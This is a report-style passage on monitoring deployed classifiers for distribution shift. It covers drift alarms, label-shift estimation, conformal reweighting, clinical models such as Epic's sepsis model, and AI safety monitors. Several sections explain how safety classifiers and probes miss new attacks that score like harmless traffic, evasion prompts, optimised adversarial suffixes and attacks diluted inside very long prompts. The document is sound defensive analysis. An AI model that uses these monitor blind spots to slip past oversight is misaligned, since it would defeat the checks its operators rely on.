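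One test of the method used a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. When the model was trained on data from before 2018, it performed almost as well on later patients, and the method raised few alarms. When it was trained on adults aged 18 to 52, its performance fell once older patients were added, and the method detected the change. Results were less consistent with small samples. With 50 patients from new hospitals, a version of the method for heart disease detected the deterioration 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

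### An alarm tested on four safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm on two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two much larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind. There were five kinds:

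- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- prompts in Singlish, which mixes English with other languages
- long harmless texts with a harmful passage inside
- prompts from public collections of attempts to evade safeguards
- harmful prompts with a computer-optimised string of text at the end

The alarm compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. Repeating this comparison after every prompt raises the chance of a false alarm, so Leong ran 50 streams without a change, recorded the highest statistic in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those maxima.

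The alarm succeeded in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. A run counted as a success if the alarm sounded only after the change and stayed quiet on a matching stream of unchanged traffic. The alarm eventually sounded in all 800 changed streams, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms.

With 100-score windows, the alarm took about 40 prompts on average to detect a change. The delay depended on the classifier and the type of change. Paraphrases took 28 to 35 prompts to detect with the small classifiers and 70 to 86 with the large ones. Optimised strings took 37 prompts with DeBERTa and 28 with Llama Guard. An alarm tuned for one classifier may therefore not work equally well for another.

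Leong stresses that the experiment tested whether the alarm detected a change in the score distribution, not a loss of accuracy. The prompts were harmless before the change and mostly harmful after it, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm. In the long-text streams, the test software cut each prompt to its first 1,000 characters. This removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 prompts, but the alarm still sounded, largely in response to harmless text.

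The change was also much larger than most operators would face. When Leong simulated streams in which only some of the traffic changed, changed prompts had to make up 20% of traffic for the alarm to detect them in at least 80% of streams. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% share but took about 930 prompts. A new attack that made up 0.1% of traffic would be far below either level.

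False alarms became more common when the harmless traffic was varied. Leong built a mixture of 3,768 prompts from several datasets, including ordinary chat, code, creative writing and long conversations, to imitate production traffic. For DeBERTa, the only classifier tested this way, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of creative writing. Recalibrating the alarm on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM's false-alarm rate on this mixture reached 100% in one run but barely changed in another.

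Leong tested the embedding measure on 120 changed streams, and it detected every one as soon as it had 100 changed prompts to compare. It responded equally fast to every kind of change, so its speed did not indicate how serious a change was.

### Estimating a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, an operator can estimate the new rate without new labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. For months the model predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, but in January that rises to 5%. The true rate may differ from 5% because the model makes errors, but the operator can estimate it from the 5% figure and the model's earlier error rates.

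The monitor audited in the first section had these error rates:

| | Harmful cases | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Not flagged | 0.20 | 0.99 |

At a base rate of 1%, it flags 1.79% of traffic. Suppose the flag rate rises to 4.95%. If π is the new base rate, then

0.80π + 0.01(1 − π) = 0.0495
0.20π + 0.99(1 − π) = 0.9505.

The operator solves these equations by inverting the table as a matrix. The inverse is

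(1 / 0.79) × [0.99, −0.01; −0.20, 0.80],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying its first row by the two observed shares gives

π = (0.99 × 0.0495 − 0.01 × 0.9505) / 0.79 = 0.05.

The base rate has risen from 1% to 5%, so the operator should add 1.65 to the log-odds of every score. This is the formula used earlier to correct a judge's labels when there are two classes; with more classes, the operator inverts a larger table.

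Lipton and colleagues state three conditions. Each class must look the same as before, every class in the new traffic must have appeared in the old data, and the monitor's confusion matrix must be invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if recall and the false-positive rate differ. The monitor doesn't need to be accurate or well calibrated, but the closer those two rates are, the more the calculation magnifies sampling errors.

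The earlier audit of the bank shows what can happen when the first condition fails. The bank's base rate was still 1%, but every score was 1.5 too high in log-odds. The monitor flagged 90% of harmful cases and 3.1% of harmless ones, or about 4% of all traffic. Calculating the base rate from the old error table gives 3.8%. An operator who trusted this estimate would add 1.35 to every score, when the correct repair is to subtract 1.5.

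Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the scores themselves instead of counting flags. Their method is a form of expectation maximisation, or EM, which repeats two steps:

1. Correct every score for the current estimate of the base rate, using Bayes' rule.
2. Average the corrected scores to get the next estimate.

The procedure starts from the old base rate and stops when the estimate settles. For example, suppose a monitor trained on 50% harmful cases gives five new cases scores of 0.90, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. These scores average 30%. Correcting the original scores for a base rate of 30% lowers the average to 22%. Repeating the correction with each new average gives 18%, then 16%, and the estimate settles at about 14%. At that base rate, the score of 0.90 becomes 0.60. Five cases are too few for a real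 estimate, but the steps are the same for a larger sample.

The EM method requires scores that were reasonably well calibrated on the old data. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on equal numbers of examples from two classes and tested it on artificial data with other base rates. When the true rate was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and inverting the error table gave 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true rate. They didn't test base rates below 10%, and an error of 4.7 percentage points would make the estimate useless for a monitor whose base rate is 1%.

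They also give a likelihood-ratio test for whether the base rate has changed, and recommend correcting the scores only if it has. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) gives a method for detecting such a change continuously as unlabelled cases arrive.

### New attacks that score low

Both estimates fail when the additional harm is of a kind that the monitor doesn't recognise. Suppose a new kind of attack appears and the monitor scores it just like a harmless request, so it flags only 1% of these attacks. In 10,000 cases:

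| | Cases before | Flagged before | Cases after | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar attacks | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| New attacks | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 99 | 9,800 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 179 | 10,000 | 179 |

The base rate has doubled from 1% to 2% and recall has fallen from 80% to 40.5%, but the flag rate is the same, so inverting the error table still gives a base rate of 1%. The distribution of scores hasn't changed either, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and EM don't detect the new attacks.

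The estimate can even move in the wrong direction. If the new attacks replace half of the familiar ones, the true base rate stays at 1%, but the monitor flags only about 140 cases and the estimated base rate falls to 0.5%. Adjusting the scores to match this estimate would lower each one by 0.7 in log-odds, and the monitor would miss even more attacks if its threshold stayed the same.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* describes a method that divides each class into subclasses and uses unlabelled data to re-estimate how common each one is. This can help if a known type of attack becomes more common, because the method doesn't require harmful cases as a group to look the same as before. It still relies on the assumption that only the subclass proportions have changed, which is false when an entirely new attack appears.

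### Reweighting old labelled cases

The operator can also reuse old labels. If long prompts were 10% of the old labelled cases and are now half of traffic, counting each old long prompt five times and each short one 0.56 times gives the sample the new mix of lengths. This works if the change is a covariate shift.

Leong used reweighting with conformal prediction, a method for deciding when a classifier should abstain. For each old labelled case, the operator subtracts the classifier's probability for the correct label from 1. Suppose the result is at most 0.30 for 90% of these cases. The method then accepts any label with a probability of at least 0.70 for a new case. A score of 0.10 gives "harmless" a probability of 0.90, so the method accepts it. At a score of 0.50, neither label reaches 0.70, so the classifier abstains and the operator can send the case to a person. If new cases come from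 the same distribution as the old ones, the accepted labels will include the correct one about 90% of the time, a share called coverage.

After a shift, the operator has to recompute the 0.30 cutoff with reweighted cases. To find the weights, Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish old prompts from new ones by their embeddings. The more an old prompt resembled the new traffic, the higher its weight. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

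For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the regression separated old and new prompts perfectly, so every old prompt received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, there was effectively no reweighting. On paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard's coverage had fallen from 89% to 17.5%, and the procedure raised it only to 19%. DeBERTa, the only classifier without this problem, improved from 39.5% to 78.5%.

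Effective sample size, a common diagnostic, would not have revealed the problem. It estimates how many equally weighted cases would carry as much information as the weighted sample. For the three collapsed classifiers it was about 300 out of 300, which looks ideal but here meant all the weights were the same.

The main cause was probably that the regression had memorised the prompts, as a large probe can when it has few labels. Text-Moderation's embeddings contain 768 numbers and Llama Guard's 4,096, but Leong had only a few hundred prompts. When Leong randomly split one set of Text-Moderation prompts into pretend "old" and "new" groups, the regression classified 94% of its training prompts correctly, but its AUC on unseen prompts was only 0.53. An operator can run the same check before trusting the weights.

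Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions prevented the collapse for the two large classifiers. On the public collections of evasion attempts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But Llama Guard's effective sample size was then only about 20, so a few old cases determined most of its result. The old labelled cases were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the test wasn't a pure covariate shift. Leong didn't measure how often the classifiers accepted both labels, which would raise coverage without identifying more harm.

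### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

An alarm that goes off at any change in the data will often do so while the monitor is still working. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, notes that changes detected without labels may not affect performance. Several newer tests are designed to raise an alarm only when errors increase.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict where a deployed model will make large errors. The method uses old labelled cases to choose a cutoff for these predictions, then tracks the share of new cases above it. The second model can be quite inaccurate and still be useful, because it only has to place most of the large errors above the cutoff. In experiments on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health data, it explained less than 30%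 of the variation in errors, but the cutoff caught 40% to 90% of the large ones.

To control false alarms, they assume that the second model won't wrongly mark more low-error cases after deployment than before. Even if that holds, the second model may miss a new kind of error. If an attack looks like harmless traffic to both models, the alarm won't go off. Sandoval and Topcu build a similar label-free alarm from their estimates of which verdicts are wrong.

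*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses labels to test whether a shift is harmful. The test works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing important has changed. For each new case, it calculates a *p*-value, which is small if the model's error is unusually large compared with its errors on old cases. If nothing has changed, all *p*-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

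One possible bet multiplies the bettor's money by 1.5 − *p*, so a *p*-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a *p*-value of 0.9 by 0.6. Fourteen *p*-values of 0.1 in a row would turn 1 dollar into 111. If nothing has changed, the bettor can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 100 is at most 1%. An operator who raises an alarm at 100 dollars can therefore check after every case and still have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

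WATCH also reweights old cases to match the new mix of inputs, so that a mild covariate shift doesn't set off the alarm. A second test examines inputs alone to detect when the mix changes. Together, the tests give three diagnoses:

| Test on inputs alone | Main test | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift |
| Change | Alarm | Covariate shift too large for reweighting |
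| No change | Alarm | Concept shift |

Prinster and colleagues illustrate three kinds of shift with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from a patient's age. A rise in the number of young adults, for whom the model already predicts well, would be a mild shift. An influx of patients older than those in the training data would be a large shift. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children would be a concept shift.

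On data from a medical spending survey, WATCH avoided the false alarms that an ordinary betting test raised after a harmless change. It detected a harmful concept shift after about 116 cases on average, compared with 537 for an earlier method that tracked errors directly and controlled false alarms to a similar degree.

Only WATCH's test on inputs works without labels. Its main test needs the correct answer for each case, so an operator could use it by labeling a small random stream of traffic. WATCH's reweighting also relies on distinguishing old inputs from new ones, the step that failed for three of Leong's classifiers. Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tabular data and small images, and left large AI models and agents to future work.

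### What an alarm justifies

A warning sign is reason to run an audit, which can identify the cause. The sign alone almost never justifies choosing a repair, because it can have different causes that require different repairs. For example, if the flag rate doubles, attacks may have become more common, all the scores may have drifted upwards, or harmless requests may now resemble attacks.

Even when WATCH diagnoses a concept shift, that doesn't determine whether recalibration is enough. A shift that changes the log-odds of harm by the same amount for every input requires only a new intercept, while one that changes which inputs indicate harm requires new weights. Nguyen and colleagues likewise don't prescribe a single response to an alarm. Their options include retraining, a deeper audit, and a trial of a new model alongside the old one.

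An operator can use the warning signs to make the audit more efficient by labeling more of the cases that look least like the old traffic or on which two monitors disagree. The weighting described earlier corrects for the uneven sampling. New attacks may look ordinary and pass both monitors, so the audit should also sample cases that do both, and the operator needs regular audits even when there are no warning signs.

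If the flag rate jumps immediately after an update to the guarded model, the operator can reverse the update or send more cases to human reviewers without waiting for the audit. The operator can also reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, as Shire and Kim did, although this doesn't reveal how many attacks the monitor now misses.

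## Clinical prediction models that failed in new hospitals

Researchers have audited the Epic Sepsis Model at many hospitals and found faults, which its maker has since tried to fix by replacing the model. The model estimates whether a hospital patient is about to develop sepsis, which contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. This version was a logistic regression that scored each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold.

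### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

Epic developed version 1 of its sepsis model on data from three health-care organisations and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was only 0.63, and the model was poorly calibrated. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Its false-positive rate was 17% and its precision was 12%.

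Moving the threshold would not have solved the problem, and recalibration could have corrected only the predicted risks. The measured recall and false-positive rate are close to what this AUC would give if the scores of patients with and without sepsis followed two bell curves of equal spread. On those curves, a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases would also trigger alerts for about 40% of patients without sepsis.

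Both the hospital and the definition of sepsis had changed. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies. Singh says Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. A similar mismatch arises when a company tests an AI monitor against a policy that differs from the one in its training data.

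### Antibiotics as an input

Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so a patient's score could rise because of a decision the alert was supposed to prompt. In the 2021 test, the model flagged sepsis that doctors had not treated in time in only 183 of the 2,552 cases.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing matters. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and used each patient's highest score up to one of three cut-off times:

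| Scores included | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

When all scores were included, the AUC at Michigan was higher than Epic had reported. Even within one hospital, changing the time period from which scores are included can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between Epic's figures and the 2021 result. Before treatment began, the model ranked patients no better than chance. An alert would have been most useful then, because in 85% of sepsis cases doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

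Early scores might also be poor because hospitals know less about a patient early on. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no inputs that depend on doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they excluded scores from after treatment began, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The lack of early data probably explains part of the drop for Epic's model. Kamran and colleagues suggest that the antibiotic input contributed to the rest, but they did not test a version of the model without it.

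If the sepsis model relies on signs that doctors have already responded, its inputs need to be changed and it must be retrained to predict sepsis before they respond. An AI monitor would need the same repair if one of its inputs recorded whether a human reviewer had already opened the case. Without that change, the monitor would do well in an audit of completed cases but give little warning of new ones.

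Alerts from a weak model can still help some patients. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, compared emergency patients whose providers could see Epic's alerts with patients who received usual care. The alert group got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital on average. The study measured the effect of the whole alert system in one emergency department, including how staff responded, so its result does not contradict the low AUC at Michigan.

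### Different results at different hospitals

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* covers a study of version 1 of the model at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the results for each hospital, which showed AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of patients, had the lowest AUCs, but AUC did not consistently fall as the sepsis rate rose. One hospital with a rate of 8.2% had an AUC of 0.70, and another with 6.5% had 0.60.

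Sepsis was probably more common in hospitals with sicker patients, whose other illnesses can look like sepsis. The lower AUCs could therefore reflect either wrong weights or a harder case mix. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that separated the two effects for 104 models of cardiovascular disease. The median AUC was 0.76 on the original data and 0.64 on new data, but 0.68 after adjusting for differences between the patients. About a third of the drop therefore came from the new patients being more alike. The same calculation can't be done for the nine hospitals from their AUCs alone.

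Patel and colleagues also pooled outside tests of Epic's other prediction tools:

| What the tool predicts | Pooled AUC | AUC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The pooled sepsis figure comes from three studies of version 1, two of them from the same Michigan hospital in overlapping periods. Some of the other low figures come from narrow groups of patients. The end-of-life tool, for instance, had an AUC of 0.82 among 215,731 older adults, but 0.71 and 0.73 in two much smaller groups of cancer patients, who were probably more like one another. The pooled results measure only ranking, so they don't show how far off the predicted risks were.

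During the COVID-19 pandemic, version 1 produced more alerts even though hospitals had fewer patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many.

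Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. If nothing else had changed and none of those patients had triggered alerts, there would still have been 953 alerts a day, for 14% of patients. The actual share was 21%, so new or sicker patients must have triggered at least 410 more alerts a day. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether these alerts were correct. If they were, the hospitals had a staffing problem. If COVID-19 merely raised scores, a higher alert threshold might have been enough, provided the model could still distinguish COVID-19 from bacterial sepsis. Switching off the alerts relieved the nurses, but it did not show which explanation was right and also removed any correct warnings.

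### Version 2, tuned to each hospital

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaced the regression with a boosted-tree model and addressed the criticisms of version 1's inputs and labels. Hospitals could also tune it on their own past patients, so version 2 combined extension with local refitting, in the terms used earlier. By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

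Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it beforehand. At each site they found the score that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
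| Score that gives 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate at that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

On the same patients, version 1 had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 ranked patients better and outperformed version 1 at every site and threshold. It also held up much better when Wong and colleagues counted only the scores that came before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

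Even after tuning, one threshold would not suit all four sites. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, the model would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan and a larger share at the other sites. A local threshold fixes this, but the need for one does not prove that the scores were miscalibrated. In a hospital where sepsis is harder to recognise, a larger share of cases will have low scores even if every score is an accurate probability.

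The difference in false positives comes from how well the model ranks patients by risk. To catch the same share of cases, Michigan would have to send alerts for 17% of patients without sepsis, about four times MetroHealth's 4%. The gap is hard to see in precision because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had Oregon's sepsis rate but kept its own recall and false-positive rate, about half of its alerts would be correct instead of a fifth.

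The cause of the gap is harder to establish because the AUCs reflect several differences between the sites at once. At Michigan, 39% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth, and earlier research suggests that sepsis is harder to predict when it develops later in a hospital stay. Michigan's patients also stayed longer and received a median of 93 scores, compared with 11 at MetroHealth, so each patient without sepsis had more chances to cross the threshold. Tuning may also have worked better at some sites than at others.

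Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If the excluded cases are counted as misses, recall at the chosen scores drops from 60% at both hospitals to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

The study may also overstate the performance of version 2, because doctors saw its alerts while version 1 ran silently. The alerts may have made doctors more likely to order cultures and antibiotics, and a patient needed both to meet the study's definition of sepsis. However, sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests that any effect was small.

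### How much did the tuning help?

Wong and colleagues could not say how version 2 would have performed without tuning, because no site tried it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Its AUC was 0.86, within the range of the tuned sites, and Epic's suggested threshold of 25 gave a recall of 62% and a false-positive rate of 12%. Much of the improvement over version 1 may therefore have come from the new model rather than the tuning. But the two studies used different patients, exclusions and definitions of sepsis, and Tuttle and colleagues expected local data to improve the model further.

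The overall result concealed large differences by age:

| Age | Sepsis cases | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 0.8% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 9% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 32% |

A lower threshold for the youngest patients would catch more of their sepsis cases, probably with few extra false alarms, although 54 cases are too few to set it precisely. A higher threshold for the oldest patients would reduce false alarms but miss more sepsis, because the model is worse at ranking these patients by risk. To improve that ranking, the model would need better weights or inputs, if any are available.

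The unit of analysis mattered even more than age. The AUC of 0.86 uses each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for those without. The median stay for those without sepsis was under five hours, which left little time for false alarms. Tuttle and colleagues then assessed each hour's score by whether sepsis followed in the next eight hours. AUC fell to 0.62 and precision fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one.

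Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours after each one, AUC fell further, to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, correct ones. Operators of monitors for AI agents have a similar choice between auditing whole sessions and single actions, and good results on sessions may hide many false alarms on actions.

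### Models that still ranked well as their calibration drifted

An older study, *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017), found a fault that is much easier to repair. It tested seven models that predicted which patients would suffer sudden kidney damage in hospital. Davis and colleagues built the models on data from patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, then tested them on the next nine years of patients. AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but all seven models came to overestimate risk. Van Calster and colleagues note that the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over that time.

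If nothing but that rate had changed, subtracting 0.23 from every patient's log-odds would have corrected the models, turning a predicted risk of 10% into about 8%. However, models built on the same patients drifted by different amounts. Overestimation grew over time in the regressions but stayed small in the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees. Davis and colleagues linked these differences to changes in how the inputs related to kidney injury. Model type alone did not determine how much a model drifted. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, on the same hospital system, found that one penalised regression for predicting death drifted about as little as a random forest.

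The 2017 study recommended updating models in response to drift instead of at fixed intervals, but it did not test any updates. Davis later helped develop the bootstrap test, described earlier, for choosing an update.

EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, drifted further. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline, but the death rate it predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The predictions rose partly because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Actual deaths fell, possibly because surgery and aftercare improved. Correcting only for the lower death rate would again have been too little. It would have lowered the predicted log-odds by about 0.4 over the period,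 but the average predicted and actual death rates suggest a reduction of about 0.7 was needed.

Calibration can vary just as widely between hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a model that predicts death from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average calibration slope was 0.50, with an expected range of 0.34 to 0.66 for a new group, so its predictions were too extreme nearly everywhere. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths had a much wider expected range, from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occurred in one hospital and about half as many in another. A hospital with little data might reasonably use the average slope, but it would have to estimate the constant from its own patients.

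*Validation is not enough* (2026) followed several clinical AI systems after deployment and also found that calibration worsened earlier and more than ranking. The decline was more closely associated with missing or delayed data than with changes in the patients. If a laboratory feed has stopped working, an operator should repair it before adjusting the scores. Refitting can still help when a hospital adopts a model developed elsewhere. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026) reports that a random forest performed moderately well at five Chinese hospitals and improved when researchers refitted it there.

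### An X-ray model that relied on the scanner

Scores from an imaging model can depend on the equipment as well as the patient. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that researchers trained on 17,587 X-rays to detect hip fractures. On a random test set from the same sites, its AUC was 0.78. When the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, body-mass index, recent falls and pain, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital details such as the scanner's make and model and the urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52.

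Age and recent falls are real risk factors, so the drop to 0.67 is not in itself a fault. But an AUC of 0.52 means the model could barely distinguish a broken hip from an intact one when the patients and circumstances were alike. The ordinary test had not revealed this because scanners and patients were related to fractures in the same way in the test set as in the training set.

A model can perform well at one hospital without detecting any fractures. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays on a scanner in its emergency department, where 20% of patients have a fracture, and 1,000 on a scanner in its outpatient clinic, where 2% do. A model that gives every emergency image a score of 0.20 and every clinic image a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated there and has an AUC of 0.73. At a hospital that uses both scanners for the same mix of patients, its AUC would be 0.50.

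If a new scanner only raised every score by the same amount, subtracting a constant from that scanner's scores would correct them, as with the Swahili requests discussed earlier. In the invented example, a separate constant for each scanner could correct the average risk but not the ranking, because all images from the same scanner have the same score. The operator therefore has to find out why scores differ between scanners before deciding whether to adjust them. A model that relies on the scanner instead of the bone needs retraining on data in which the two are not linked.

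### The cases compared

| Case | Fault | Repair tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1 before treatment | Ranking no better than chance, possibly because of the antibiotic input | New model with local tuning (version 2) | AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors acted, at four health systems |
| Epic version 1 during COVID-19 | 43% more alerts, cause unknown | Michigan switched alerts off | Fewer interruptions, but no warnings |
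| Epic version 2 at four health systems | Different thresholds needed and unequal ranking | Local tuning at every site | AUC still 0.82 to 0.92, and false-positive rate 4% to 17% at equal recall |
| Kidney-injury models | Overestimated risk with stable ranking | None in the 2017 study | Error grew in the regressions and stayed small in the random forest and neural network |
| EuroSCORE | Overestimated risk with stable ranking | None during the period studied | Predicted deaths rose from 1.4 to 2.7 times actual deaths |
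| Hip-fracture model | Reliance on patient and scanner details | None | AUC of 0.52 on matched cases |

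## AI monitors that met new traffic or a new underlying model

AI monitors have missed most attacks in very long prompts, failed on harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets, and given unreliable probabilities for answers from other language models. These failures may mean that the scores have shifted, that the weights no longer separate harmful cases from harmless ones, or that evidence of harm never reaches the final score. Many published tests report errors at only one threshold, so telling these causes apart can take some calculation.

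### Attacks inside very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their Gemini probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long, and tested the probes on prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. They built the long prompts by combining a request with the code of several software projects. They placed attacks at the start, at the end or just before the last project.

The probes differed mainly in how they combined information from individual tokens. The simplest averaged the tokens' scores. An attention probe also computes a weight for each token and takes the weighted average of the scores, so suspicious passages can count for more.

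| How the probe combined tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, highest-scoring tokens in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in the training data | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

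A plain average of token scores dilutes a short attack, and weighting the tokens by attention only delays the dilution until prompts get longer. Suppose an attack has 50 tokens and each gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the attack has a total weight of 7,500 and the other 950 tokens have 950, so the attack makes up 89% of the total. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, its share is only 0.8%. If attack tokens score 10 and all others score −2, the short prompt scores 8.7 and the long one scores −1.9, close to the −2 of a harmless prompt.

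Taking the highest-scoring tokens causes the opposite problem, because longer prompts are more likely to contain stray high scores. With either rule, typical scores depend on prompt length, so a threshold chosen on short prompts will be wrong for long ones.

The attention probe's errors fit this explanation. It flagged 0.3% of short harmless prompts but none of the 812 long ones, which suggests that long prompts of every kind scored lower. A lower threshold for long prompts might therefore recover many of the missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts, and their main results don't include a separate threshold for long prompts or an AUC.

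The error rates don't show whether a threshold for long prompts would solve most of the problem or very little of it. The probe flagged none of 812 harmless prompts, so its true false-positive rate was probably below 0.5%. If the scores of long attacks and long harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal spread, a probe that catches 12% of attacks at a false-positive rate that low must have an AUC of at least about 0.85. Lowering its threshold to flag 1% of long harmless prompts would then catch at least 19% of the attacks. If the true false-positive rate was one in 100,000, the same change would catch 78%.

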